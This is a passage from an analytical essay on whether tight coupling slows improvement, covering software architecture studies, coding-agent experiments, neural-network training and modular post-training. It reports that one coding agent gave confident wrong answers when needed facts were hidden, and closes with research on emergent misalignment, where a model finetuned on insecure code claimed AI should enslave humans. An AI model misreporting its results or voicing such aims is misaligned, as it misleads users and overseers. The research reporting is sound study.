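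Sturtevant's productivity analysis compared each of 178 developers with their own work in other releases. Managers may give the hardest code to their best engineers, which would distort a comparison between people who worked on the core and people who didn't. Developers wrote fewer lines in releases when more of their work was in core files, and the effect was stronger for bug fixes than for new features. For new features, his fitted model implies that moving from no core work to only core work would cut a developer's output by about 46%.

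Lines of code are a crude measure of output, though, because a short change to a central file may be worth more than a long one elsewhere. Core files may also show more bugs for reasons other than coupling, since they tend to handle a product's main functions and users run them constantly and find their bugs. The thesis also reports a roughly tenfold difference in staff turnover. This is the largest effect and the hardest to interpret, because managers decide who works where and people leave for many reasons.

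In *Technical Debt and System Architecture*, MacCormack and Sturtevant (2016) compared two systems with more than 20,000 components each, one with a hierarchical design and the other with a large core. In both, tightly coupled components cost significantly more to maintain than peripheral ones, but the likely benefit of redesign differed a great deal between the two. The higher maintenance costs in both systems make it less likely that the defect result was specific to Iron Bridge. However, this evidence compares parts within a product, whereas premise 1 compares whole designs.

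### Two ways to measure coupling

Comparing whole designs requires a single number for each, and researchers disagree about which to use. One option, propagation cost, is the share of cells in a design structure matrix that are filled once indirect effects are included. In the four-component matrix from the first section, 10 of the 16 cells are already filled. Component 3 also affects component 1 indirectly, through component 2. This fills an eleventh cell, so the propagation cost is 11/16, or 69%.

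In *Decoupling Level*, Mo, Cai and colleagues object that propagation cost depends on a system's size. Among the open-source projects they measured, 70% of those with more than 1,000 files had a propagation cost below 20%, compared with about 48% of the smaller ones. Their alternative measure, decoupling level, rises with the share of a system that consists of small modules people can replace without affecting the rest. A system of 100 files scores 100% if the files are divided into 25 independent four-file modules, but 35% if they are all in a single module.

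They also checked how stable the two measures were across consecutive releases of 16 projects without major redesigns. Propagation cost typically varied by 12% of its average and decoupling level by 2%. In one commercial product, decoupling level fell from 65% to 48% after a redesign that the architect had expected to help, while propagation cost hardly changed. The developers had added a new interface but left large loops of dependencies behind it, which they removed over the following releases.

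Across 41 projects, maintenance tended to be easier when decoupling level was higher and propagation cost was lower. One test of this was how often bug fixes kept returning to the same files, which had a correlation of −0.77 with decoupling level and +0.65 with propagation cost.

A much larger study reversed that ranking. In *Understanding Architectural Complexity, Maintenance Burden, and Developer Sentiment*, Yuanfang Cai, He and colleagues examined 1,252 Java and C++ projects at Google, each with at least 500 files and 20 active developers. For each project, they calculated the share of coding over six months that went into new features rather than bug fixes. Projects with a higher propagation cost devoted a smaller share to features, measured by either lines of code or hours of coding, and both results remained significant after correction for 30 comparisons. Decoupling level, which Cai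 helped to invent, had no significant relationship with either measure of that share, so the findings did not favour the researchers' own metric.

Cai and colleagues suspect that the cause is a programming framework, common in Google's Java code, in which "connector" files link to many others and make separate modules appear merged. If so, decoupling level counts links that matter little when someone changes the code. Whatever the cause, whether coupled software is harder to improve may depend on the measure used.

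The Google study measured each project only once and did not control for age. An old project may have both tangled code and few features left to add. Before-and-after comparisons would be better evidence. Cai and colleagues cite one from 2019, in which Nayebi and colleagues found that bug fixes took fewer days and fewer lines of code after a company untangled its architecture.

### Where less coupling does not help

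Fleming and Sorenson (2001), in *Technology as a Complex Adaptive System*, applied Kauffman's fitness landscapes to patents. They estimated how interdependent an invention's parts were from how readily inventors had recombined the same kinds of part before, and how useful the invention was from later citations. Citations peaked at an intermediate level of interdependence. Very interdependent combinations did badly, as premise 1 would suggest, but so did combinations of parts that hardly interacted. This does not directly contradict premise 1, because citations measure how useful one invention was rather than how fast a technology improves. It does suggest that some interactions between parts make inventions more useful.

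*Modularity and Innovation*, a 2004 study by Ethiraj and Levinthal, simulated what happens when designers draw the boundaries between modules in the wrong places. With too few modules, the designers' search was limited and they settled early on inferior solutions. Too many modules did more damage. Teams working on separate modules repeatedly disrupted one another's work through dependencies that the boundaries ignored, and the design kept changing without improving. Drawing a boundary between two parts of a system doesn't remove the dependencies between them, and it can hide those dependencies from the people making changes.

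Whitney also argues that, because of physical limits, engineers can't remove some dependencies without giving up too much. Chip designers deliberately mismatch the electrical properties of neighbouring parts so that one barely affects the next, but a machine that transmits a lot of power would lose too much of it this way. Designers of jet engines and similar machines also spend much of their effort predicting and containing side effects, which grow with the power the machine handles. A more loosely coupled engine might be easier to improve but still perform worse for years. Premise 1 could therefore be true without giving these designers a reason to change anything.

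### When AI edits the code

Coding agents are AI systems that read, write and test software with little supervision. Tight coupling might not slow them down, because they can read linked files quickly and rerun tests as often as they like. Or it might slow them as much as it slows human programmers, because their changes can also break distant code.

Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, had agents write whole programs from scratch. Each agent either worked alone or could hand parts of the job to subagents, which are further copies of a model working at the same time. On randomly chosen tasks, subagents raised the share of hidden tests passed by about 1 to 5 percentage points and cost 2.6 to 3.8 times as much. Two runs of the same setup on the same task differed by about 7 points on average.

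The evidence on coupling comes from longer runs, some lasting up to 20 hours, in which programs sometimes failed tests they had passed earlier. Lyu and colleagues looked for the edit responsible. The most common cause was what they call a coupling break, in which the agent changes code that every input passes through, usually by adding an error check that rejects valid inputs other features need. Coupling breaks account for 15 of the 22 breaks they could explain in runs with subagents and 15 of the 27 in runs with a single agent.

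In one run, an agent rebuilding a compiler added a check that rejected any string followed by a line break, a pattern that occurs in every import line in the language. The agent then ran 27 tests, which all passed because they used only one-line programs. In 14 of the 15 coupling breaks in runs with subagents, the agent tested its change, but never with an input that the change had broken. Tests that were easy to run therefore gave little protection. To choose the right test, the agent would have had to know which distant features its edit could affect.

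The same study offers some support for modular code. On one task, rebuilding a program that displays differences between files, the single agent wrote all 7,728 lines in one file. The group with subagents wrote 22 files and scored clearly higher, even at equal cost. Telling a single agent to split its work the same way accounted for at most a quarter of the lead. On another task, the single agent again put everything in one file, but the two setups scored about the same. Lyu and colleagues studied only three tasks at this length, mostly with one run per setup. They observed a link between modular code and higher scores but did not test whether it was causal.

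Ethiraj and Levinthal's warning about badly placed boundaries has a close parallel in an extra run by Lyu and colleagues, in which agents rebuilt an interpreter for the programming language Lua. The main agent built the core and delegated the nine standard libraries to subagents. The program failed 76 tests that a single agent's version passed. It failed 69 of them because two libraries needed access to a record of running functions inside the core, and no agent had taken responsibility for providing that access.

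Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, compared divided and undivided work more directly. On a tightly coupled task, updating code to a new version of a library, OpenAI's Codex succeeded in two of six runs when it divided the work and in three of three when it didn't. Anthropic's Claude Code succeeded in one of six divided runs and one of three undivided ones. On a set of independent fixes, Codex succeeded in three of three runs either way. Claude Code also completed every run, and finished about 30% sooner with subagents.

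Mohammadi and colleagues call the comparison exploratory, and these samples are too small to support a stronger claim. If dividing the work made no difference, Codex's five successes would still fall in this pattern about 12% of the time.

Their larger experiments give more evidence about why coupling causes trouble for an agent. The researchers invented four programming libraries, so that no model could have seen them in training, and asked models to update code from one version of a library to the next. Without the rules for the new version, none of 154 attempts met even one of the 12 requirements. With the rules and the source code in the prompt, 299 of 300 attempts met at least nine. In another test, eight groups of files each depended on a value stored elsewhere. When the researchers hid some of the values, the agent failed exactly the tests that relied on them. Moving a value further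 from where the agent needed it in the supplied text made no measurable difference.

For these agents, a link between two pieces of code did little harm when they had the relevant facts. In the random-search model, by contrast, the searcher redraws every linked component blindly. Someone still has to find the facts, though, and each change to a more coupled system requires more of them. When a fact was missing, several agents carried on anyway. With every required value hidden, Claude Code running the Opus model reported that it was blocked in all eight trials, while Codex gave a confident wrong answer each time.

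### Does messy code slow agents down?

If agents can cope with links between components by reading more, badly organised code should make them read more rather than fail more often. Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) found roughly this in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* Both work at SonarSource, which sells software for checking code quality and so has an interest in the answer.

In one experiment, researchers tested Claude Code, running the model Claude Sonnet 4.6, on six pairs of code repositories built for the purpose. The repositories in each pair behaved identically, but one had far more of the faults that SonarSource's product detects, such as duplicated logic and overlong functions. Claude Code attempted 33 tasks ten times on each version, for 660 trials in all. It passed 91.3% of the hidden tests on the cleaner code and 92.1% on the messier code. On the cleaner code it read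 about 7% fewer tokens, wrote about 8% fewer, and returned 34% less often to files it had already edited.

Cleaner code reduced reading most on tasks that crossed module boundaries, where the agent read 11% fewer tokens. On tasks concentrated in one complicated piece of code, the agent read slightly more, because tidying had spread the logic over more places. Results varied widely between tasks. Excluding the control tasks, the agent read less with cleaner code on 16 tasks and more on 11.

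This study is a weaker test of coupling than its size suggests. The two versions in each pair share the same architecture, so the links between modules barely differ. Pass rates above 90% leave little room for either version to do better. The hidden tests covered only the new behaviour, and Trivedi and Schmitt did not check whether the agent had broken anything else in the repository, which is the kind of damage that coupling causes.

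In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took sequences of three real changes from 50 Python projects and had agents attempt each later change twice, once starting from the human developers' code and once from the agent's own earlier work. The agents' completion rate on the new tasks was 5.6 percentage points lower when they started from their own work. The gap was 14 points when all the earlier tests also had to pass.

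Nearly all of that gap came from faults the agents had already introduced. In 68% of cases, the agent's own starting code failed tests from earlier changes, and only 1.9% of those cases ended with everything working. When that code passed the earlier tests, agents did about as well starting from it as from the developers' code. If a change breaks a coupled component and nobody notices, the harm would therefore come mainly from the fault staying in the code, where later agents rarely repair it.

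Pan and colleagues also found no clear link between failure on the next task and the number of other pieces of code that depended on the agent's earlier changes, a measure close to connectivity. But only 36 of the cases they analysed were failures of the relevant kind. For a one-standard-deviation increase in dependents, their estimate is compatible with anything from a one-third drop in the odds of failure to a more than fivefold rise. The projects were also small, with a median of 1,744 lines of code, and the developers' version of a typical change touched 17 lines in one file. Sturtevant found his threefold difference in defects in a product with roughly 12,000 files, and nobody has yet followed coding agents through years of changes to a system of that size.

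## Whether coupling has slowed capability progress in neural networks

If each weight of a neural network is treated as a component, a small modern language model has about seven billion components. Changing a weight in the first layer affects nearly all the others. Only equally early weights affect it in turn, so even the smallest cluster containing it includes almost the whole network, and *d** is in the billions. With γ = 1, the formula of McNerney and colleagues implies that doubling the total number of attempts would reduce the error by about one part in ten billion. Halving the error would require multiplying the number of attempts by a number about two billion digits long.

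Networks of this size have improved quickly, so at least one of the model's assumptions must fail for them. Their weights are certainly coupled, but the assumption of blind redraws fails, because training calculates a direction and then adjusts the current weights slightly in that direction. Premise 2 (that monolithic networks are coupled) therefore holds at the level of weights, but premise 3 (that people improve AI by the kind of search that coupling slows) doesn't.

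### Three ways to the bottom of a bowl

A small example shows how much the search rule matters. In it, 100 parameters each have a best value, and the error is the sum of their squared distances from those values. With two parameters, a graph of the error would be a round bowl, and 100 parameters give the same shape in more dimensions.

Under McNerney and colleagues' rule, a searcher with every parameter in one cluster redraws all 100 at once and keeps the result if the error falls. A draw succeeds only if it lands closer to the bottom than the current point, which means inside a 100-dimensional ball centred on the bottom. Halving the error divides the ball's radius by √2 and its volume by 2^50, or about a quadrillion. The total number of attempts therefore has to grow by a factor of about a quadrillion for each halving. The model's formula gives the same exponent, because γ is ½ for a squared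 distance and γ*d* is therefore 50 when *d* = 100.

A second searcher starts from the current point, picks a random direction and moves to the lowest point on that line. In 100 dimensions, almost every direction is nearly perpendicular to the direction of the minimum, so the average step removes only 1% of the error. Since 0.99^69 is about 0.5, each halving of the error takes about 69 steps. Finding the best length for each step takes an extra measurement or two. If the searcher instead fixes the length in advance, at about an eighth of the distance to the minimum, and keeps only the steps that reduce the error, each halving takes about 170 attempts.

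The third searcher knows the gradient, the slope of the error with respect to every parameter. In a round bowl, the steepest downhill direction points straight at the bottom, so a single step of the right length reaches it.

| Search | Halving the error with 100 parameters | Halving the error with 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Redraw everything blindly | Total attempts grow by a factor of 2^50 | Total attempts grow by a factor of 2^3,500,000,000 |
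| Random directions, best step length | About 69 steps | About 4.9 billion steps |
| Gradient, best step length | 1 step | 1 step |

Starting from the current design removes the exponential penalty, and using the gradient removes the remaining dependence on the number of parameters. Backpropagation computes the gradient by working backwards through the network to find the slope for every weight. This takes roughly twice as much compute as calculating the output, however many weights there are.

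### Why real networks are harder

In the round bowl, the best value of each parameter doesn't depend on the others, but in a network it does. Suppose the error depends 100 times more strongly on the sum of two weights than on their difference. Raising one weight then increases the error a lot unless the other falls by the same amount. The bowl becomes a narrow diagonal valley. Gradient descent has to take short steps to avoid overshooting the steep sides, so it moves slowly along the valley floor. With the best fixed step length, halving the error can take about 17 steps, or about 1,700 if the ratio is 10,000 instead of 100.

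If the valley ran parallel to one of the axes, giving each weight its own step length would solve the problem, and the standard training algorithms do something like this. This doesn't work when the valley is diagonal. So coupling between weights does slow gradient descent, but how much depends on how stretched the valley is, not directly on the number of weights.

Real loss surfaces cause other problems for training. The gradient describes only the surface nearby, so following it can lead to a plateau or a poor local minimum. Training programs estimate the gradient from a small sample of the data, which makes the estimate noisy. In a network with many layers, gradients can also shrink towards zero or grow out of control. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, list exploding and vanishing gradients among the things that break as models grow, and argue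 that much research on model design has consisted of removing such obstacles to scale. For example, researchers changed how networks set their starting weights and where they rescale the numbers passing between layers. Coupling may therefore have created some of the work needed to make large networks trainable.

The comparison suggests the hypothesis that coupling slows progress little where training can use a score to adjust every parameter at once, and more where no such score exists and people have to try a change and see what happens. The score can be something other than next-token prediction. In reinforcement learning, for example, a program may only mark a finished answer right or wrong, but the training algorithm can still use that mark to make the choices that led to a correct answer more likely. However, the score has to cover whatever the developers care about, because the gradient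 carries no information about anything the score leaves out.

### The record

The computer scientist Richard Sutton made the best-known historical argument for relying on such scores in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He observed that researchers kept trying to build their own understanding of a problem into their programs, which helped at first, but that general methods that could use more computation did much better in the long run. He singled out two such methods, search and learning. In chess, massive search defeated the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook systems built on knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, learning from data later displaced hand-designed detectors of edges and other features.

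Many of the systems that were overtaken in Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" had parts that people had designed separately, but they differed from their successors in more than coupling. They also contained human assumptions that were sometimes wrong and that didn't improve as computers got faster. Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Kasparov in 1997, was built from parts that engineers could change separately. The essay therefore doesn't show that monolithic designs are better than modular ones, though its history does count against the idea that dividing up a problem by hand is enough to speed up progress.

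In November 2026 OpenAI published a more direct record, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, says that most techniques in modern AI harness a single predictor trained on a very large body of data, even though modern AI may look like conventional software, with different techniques for different capabilities. He released measurements of how well successive versions of that predictor had performed.

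The measure of progress here is log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss. It is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability a model assigns to each token in a test text, so lower is better. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) illustrates it with the sentence "I really like chocolate", where the model is given the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) repeats OpenAI's figures of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are plain averages per token, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

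*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) is an analysis for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It uses OpenAI's tests of 13 models on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

A slow stretch followed by a sharp drop resembles the progress of a design with one bottleneck in McNerney and colleagues' model, but there is a simpler explanation. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. When it solved the problem around March 2026, it could apply two years of ordinary research at once and use computing power that it had not yet exploited. The measurements are also open to some doubt. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares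 Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens, and reports that the company admits to having little held-out data. He adds that Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

Loss also misses much of the progress. Mowshowitz observes that it hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concludes that OpenAI's gains from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. Lorica (2026) compares GPT-4o and o3 in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. The two models had similar pretraining loss, yet o3 scored 149 for capability and GPT-4o only 127. Much of that gap came from reinforcement learning. Ivanov studied open-weight reasoning models in *At fixed perplexity,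 open weight models improve 52%*. Among those whose base networks had equal perplexity, scores on a broad capability index still rose about half as fast as at the frontier of the whole group (52%, 95% confidence interval 35% to 75%).

A loss curve can also break from its trend without a matching break in measured capability. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that the 2026 break in OpenAI's loss curve does not appear in two capability indices, and that METR researchers have suggested a possible explanation, which is that models may differ in how well they use longer outputs. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) also presents a falling loss curve, for Anthropic's models, and likewise warns that loss leaves out reinforcement learning.

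These gains fit the hypothesis. Post-training changes the same densely connected weights as pretraining, and it produced large improvements once developers had rewards that a program could check. But nobody has trained a modular model with the same data, money and computing power, so we cannot tell from the record whether a less coupled design would have improved faster. The gains do rule out the prediction that a network with billions of coupled weights can hardly improve.

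### Changing anything changes everything

Training uses a gradient to adjust the weights, but developers have no gradient for most of their other decisions, such as which data to collect, how to design the network, how long each stage of training should last and in what order the stages should run. They mostly learn whether a choice was good by training a model and testing it. This search looks more like the one McNerney and colleagues describe, although developers usually modify a recipe that already works.

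In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), D. Sculley and colleagues at Google described how coupled design decisions in machine learning can be, and called this the CACE principle, for "changing anything changes everything". For example, a model might estimate whether someone will click on an advertisement from the time of day, the person's location and their latest search. If engineers add a fourth input, such as the type of device, training may change the weights of the other three, because the new input carries some of the same information. Removing an input or changing how often it takes certain values can do the same. Sculley and colleagues extended the principle to training settings, the choice of data and nearly every other adjustment a developer can make.

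One remedy they considered was to train separate models and combine their predictions. This can work, but combining the predictions may couple the models again. Combining models helps most when they make different mistakes, so a team can make its own model more accurate but the combined system worse if its model's remaining mistakes are more like those of the other models.

Taken literally, the principle fills every cell of a design structure matrix, which would make all machine-learning systems equally and completely coupled. The strength of the links matters more than whether they exist. Patel and Han measured the link between a model's recipe and its training data. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building and training a model and a public text collection released that year. They then trained small models with different combinations, such as an old recipe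 with new data, and tested them on ten relatively easy benchmarks.

Improvements to the data and to the training recipe were mostly independent. A formula that added their separate effects accounted for 88% of the variation in scores. A team working on data could therefore expect most of its gains to survive a change in the network's design, and vice versa. By 2025, better data had made training 12 times as compute-efficient, and better recipes had made it 3.7 times as efficient.

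The remaining 12% includes both interaction and noise, so the link between data and recipe may be weaker still. But six years of progress made the separate effects large, and an additive formula can then fit well even if some combinations interact in ways that matter. The models were also tiny by current standards. Patel and Han suspect that careful data filtering matters less for large models and may harm them, because it leaves so little text that developers have to repeat it dozens of times.

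Scale is itself tightly coupled to other components. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new methods help only a little, or even do harm, when training uses little computation, and become more useful as computation grows. In his example, which uses invented numbers, a mixture of experts improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a small training run and by a factor of 4 in one 100,000 times larger. Researchers who tested the method only at the small scale might reasonably drop it.

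This takes away some of the advantage of breaking a problem into parts. Simon's faulty safe was easy to open because each dial clicked when it was set correctly. If a change's benefit shows only in a full-sized model, developers find out whether it works only after a very expensive training run. Predictable scaling helps because developers can test a method at several small sizes and extrapolate. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) describes how loss falls as a power law in model size, data and computation. Although such a curve looks like an experience curve, its exponent doesn't measure coupling, because the horizontal axis shows training resources rather than the number of attempts at a better design.

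### Catastrophic forgetting

Developers train a language model in stages, and each stage changes weights set by earlier stages. A network that learns something new can lose much of what it could do before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The gradient for the new task reflects error on that task alone, so training can overwrite weights that the old skills depend on.

*Train Separately, Merge Together* (Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example of coupling in post-training. The researchers trained a mathematics version of a general chat model with seven billion parameters. When they used only mathematical examples in supervised finetuning, its mathematics score rose from 23.6 to 33.6, but its chat score fell from 48.9 to 15.7. When they mixed in general examples, the mathematics score rose to 41.9 and the chat score fell only to 40.9. Adding general data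 also prevented most of the damage to chat in versions for code, tool use and safety, and changed their scores in their own subjects by at most 2.3 points.

Some of the low chat scores may reflect skills that the new weights never had, because each version combined a frozen copy of the chat model's processing layers with new layers taken from an earlier model that had not been through chat training. Whatever the cause, the remedy was to put the neglected skill back into the score, and the researchers didn't need to separate the weights for chat from those for mathematics.

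That remedy requires developers to still have suitable examples for the old skills, decide how much of each kind to include, and process all of them again. They also can't always use it at the stage of training where a skill needs protection. Morrison and colleagues explain that safety training has no data suitable for reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. If reinforcement learning on mathematics and code comes last, it can therefore weaken what the model learned about safety earlier.

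The same dependence affects how teams work. In a conventional pipeline, the teams working on mathematics, code and tool use all contribute data to one training run. When one team changes its data, the mixture changes for the others. Finding a good mixture requires repeated training, which Morrison and colleagues describe as quite costly. Teams may also have to wait for one another, because a finished improvement reaches users only after the next joint run.

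### Training the parts separately

Morrison and colleagues built BAR (Branch-Adapt-Route) to remove this dependence between subjects. They wanted to add mathematics, code, tool use and safety to the chat model without training on everything together, and to be able to replace any of the four later.

The chat model is a transformer, the standard design for language models. Each of its layers contains an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network, which then processes each token on its own. BAR keeps one attention block per layer but puts several feed-forward networks side by side as experts. One expert, called the anchor, is a frozen copy of the original feed-forward network, and each new subject has its own expert.

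For each subject, the researchers trained a model that contained only the anchor and one new expert. The mathematics and code experts went through midtraining, supervised finetuning and reinforcement learning, while the tool-use and safety experts had only supervised finetuning. The four projects could run at different times and on different hardware. The researchers then placed all the experts in one network, averaged any shared weights that had diverged, and froze everything except the router. Training the router on 5% of the finetuning data was enough for it to learn to weight the experts for each token.

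They compared the result with several other ways of adding the same subjects, using 19 benchmarks in seven categories. The overall score is the average of all seven categories, including knowledge and reasoning, which are not shown here.

| Model | Overall | Chat | Math | Code | Tool use | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 31.3 | 48.9 | 23.6 | 11.8 | 25.3 | 51.3 |
| BAR | 49.1 | 38.7 | 56.2 | 49.9 | 45.6 | 94.0 |
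| Further training on the new subjects in sequence | 45.3 | 38.8 | 45.0 | 42.9 | 40.9 | 93.1 |
| All post-training repeated | 47.8 | 43.9 | 48.7 | 43.6 | 45.3 | 92.8 |
| Midtraining and post-training repeated | 50.5 | 43.2 | 55.9 | 59.6 | 45.9 | 90.4 |

BAR's 1.3-point lead over the model that repeated only post-training is weak evidence for modularity, because BAR's mathematics and code experts had midtraining and that model didn't. The model that repeated both midtraining and post-training is a fairer comparison, and it scored 1.4 points higher than BAR. It was also a single network of ordinary size, while BAR had five sets of feed-forward networks. Joint training on all the data still gave the best overall performance, as the hypothesis predicts.

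BAR did better on safety than either retrained model, which fits the researchers' explanation that late reinforcement learning erodes earlier safety training. However, BAR's chat score fell about ten points from the original model's, compared with five or six when the researchers retrained on everything. The new experts affected general conversation even though the anchor remained in the network unchanged.

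The strongest evidence for separation comes from upgrading individual experts. When the researchers replaced BAR's code expert with one trained on newer data and with reinforcement learning, the code score rose 16.5 points, from 33.4 to 49.9. Chat rose by 1.9, and mathematics, tool use, safety, knowledge and reasoning each changed by no more than half a point. Adding reinforcement learning to the mathematics expert raised the mathematics score by 13 points and moved no other category by more than 1.1. In a design structure matrix of the subjects, the mathematics and code columns would be almost empty off the diagonal.

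### What an update costs

A developer who adds subjects one at a time saves compute by training only the new expert. Suppose training on each subject takes one unit of compute. Retraining on everything each time takes one unit for the first subject, two for the second and so on, or *k*(*k* + 1)/2 units for *k* subjects. Training only the new expert each time takes *k* units in total.

| Subjects added | Retraining on everything each time | Training only the new expert |
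|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 4 |
| 10 | 55 | 10 |
| 20 | 210 | 20 |

The total compute for repeated retraining grows with the square of the number of subjects, while BAR's grows linearly. In practice the gap is somewhat smaller, because each expert trains alongside the anchor, which takes more compute than training an ordinary model of the same size, and the router needs retraining after every change. If the developer waits until improvements in ten subjects are ready and retrains once, both methods use about ten units of compute. The advantage of separate experts therefore depends on how often the developer wants to release an improvement in one subject without waiting for the rest.

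Here coupling measurably adds computation and delay. The developer can avoid both by training on the new subjects in sequence, but in this experiment that approach ended 5.2 points behind full retraining.

### How separate the experts really were

BAR's predecessors show why it couldn't separate the experts completely. Branch-Train-MiX (Sukhbaatar et al., 2024) trains whole models independently on different kinds of data, combines them into a mixture of experts with a router, and then trains the combined network further. FlexOlmo (Shi et al., 2025) keeps the original model in the network as a common reference, freezes its shared layers, and trains only the new feed-forward networks. Both methods were designed for pretraining.

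The FlexOlmo rule of freezing shared layers failed when Morrison and colleagues applied it to post-training. A model that learns to use tools has to handle new tokens, such as those that mark a function call, and the layers that read and write tokens are shared. The expert trained on tool use scored 20.3 on that subject with these layers frozen, about the same as before training, and 46.4 with them unfrozen. Reinforcement learning on mathematics made no progress until the researchers also unfroze the attention blocks and other shared layers. They think the rule fails in post-training because it changes broader behaviour, while pretraining mainly adds knowledge, which the feed-forward networks can hold.

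Training each model independently caused the opposite problem. Morrison and colleagues' version of Branch-Train-MiX scored 62.1 in mathematics, well above BAR, but only 32.1 in code and 46.7 overall. Its experts had no common anchor and combined less well. Averaging the weights of separately midtrained models, without a router, produced a nearly useless network that scored 6.5. Independently trained parts seem to need a common standard to work together, much as Baldwin and Clark's computer modules needed design rules. In BAR, the anchor and the shared layers provide that standard, and averaging the shared layers worked only because they had not diverged too much.

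The experts also depend on one another when the model runs. BAR normally uses all five for every token. With four active, the overall score fell only from 49.1 to 48.2. With three, it fell to 36.8, and the mathematics score fell from 56.2 to 19.5. Each additional expert makes the network larger, and running it then takes more compute, so a developer with 20 subjects would need a much better router. Nobody knows yet whether the method works as well in models hundreds of times larger, or for subjects that overlap more than code and safety do.

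A new base model is the largest remaining problem. Each expert was trained from a particular base and fits its shared layers, so anyone who replaces the base has to retrain all the experts. In a matrix whose components are the base, four experts and the router, a new expert affects only itself and the router, so its connectivity is 2. A new base affects all six components. Since improving another component can't improve the base, the base's smallest cluster has six members, and *d** is 6. Dividing the subjects among experts makes each expert easier to update, but the base remains the bottleneck. McNerney and colleagues' exponent doesn't carry over exactly, because retraining an expert with a proven recipe is far less risky than a random redraw, but the computation needed to replace the base still grows with every expert.

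The value of the experts therefore depends on how long a base model stays in use. If gw's reconstruction of OpenAI's releases is right, the base model behind GPT-6.2 Astra came five to six months after the base model of March 2026, and an expert built on the earlier model would then have needed retraining.

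## How changing one behaviour of a model changes others

Replacing BAR's code expert hardly changed its safety score, because safety had a separately trained expert. Most developers train all of a model's weights together, so further training aimed at one behaviour can alter any of the others. If what is true of capability is also true of safety properties (Premise 4), progress on making a model safer should be slower when each round of training disturbs more of its behaviours.

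Developers also depend on coupling between behaviours, although that prediction covers only its risks. They can't train a model on every situation in which it might lie, so they train it on some and hope that coupling makes it more honest in the rest.

### A transfer table

A transfer table has a row for each behaviour and a column for each training intervention. Each entry is how much the intervention changes the behaviour, and it can be positive, zero or negative.

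Here is an invented example with a network of only two weights. Each round of training moves the weights in the direction that most improves one behaviour, which is that behaviour's gradient. Suppose the gradient is (1, 2) for refusing dangerous requests, (−2, 0) for answering harmless ones and (0, 2) for reporting failures truthfully. For a small step, training on behaviour *j* changes the score *S* of behaviour *i* by about

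Δ*S*ᵢ ≈ η × (*g*ᵢ · *g*ⱼ)

where η is the step size and the dot means multiplying the matching numbers of the two gradients and adding the results. With η = 1, refusal training changes the score for harmless requests by 1 × (−2) + 2 × 0 = −2 points. The whole table is as follows.

| | Refusal training | Helpfulness training | Truthfulness training |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Refuses dangerous requests** | +5 | −2 | +4 |
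| **Answers harmless requests** | −2 | +4 | 0 |
| **Reports failures truthfully** | +4 | 0 | +4 |

One round of each kind of training gains 17 points in total. If the three behaviours used separate weights, each kind of training would change only the behaviour it targets and the total gain would be 13 points, so coupling speeds up progress here.

Suppose instead that truthful reporting improves when the second weight falls, so that its gradient is (0, −2). Every entry keeps its size, but the two that link refusing and reporting change from +4 to −4. The same three rounds now gain one point. A design structure matrix would mark the same seven cells in both versions, and the connectivities would be identical.

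McNerney and colleagues' model doesn't distinguish these cases because it redraws the cost of each linked component independently. With γ = 1 and two linked components each at a tenth of its maximum cost, independent redraws lower the total cost 2% of the time. If the two new costs were always equal, the chance would be 10%, the same as for a single component, and each success would lower both costs. If a low cost for one always meant a high cost for the other, with the two adding up to one component's maximum, no redraw would succeed.

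The formula for small steps makes the table symmetric, but real training takes many steps and its results are less symmetric. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, compared models that other researchers had trained on bad advice. Training on risky financial advice shifted a model towards harmful answers on medical questions by 51 nats, a unit of log-probability. Training on bad medical advice shifted a model towards harmful answers on financial questions by 11 nats. The two sets of questions differ, so the sizes are only roughly comparable, but both entries have the same sign.

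### Emergent misalignment

The best-known case of harmful transfer comes from *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). Betley, Warncke and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o further training on 6,000 coding tasks, in which each example answer contained a security hole and no comment or explanation. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time.

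The researchers then asked the retrained GPT-4o eight open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A second model graded the answers for harm, and the researchers discarded incoherent ones. The retrained model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans, while the original never did. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment.

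These rates depend heavily on the questions asked. Nadaf points out that the rate for insecure code was 6% on a wider set of 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance.

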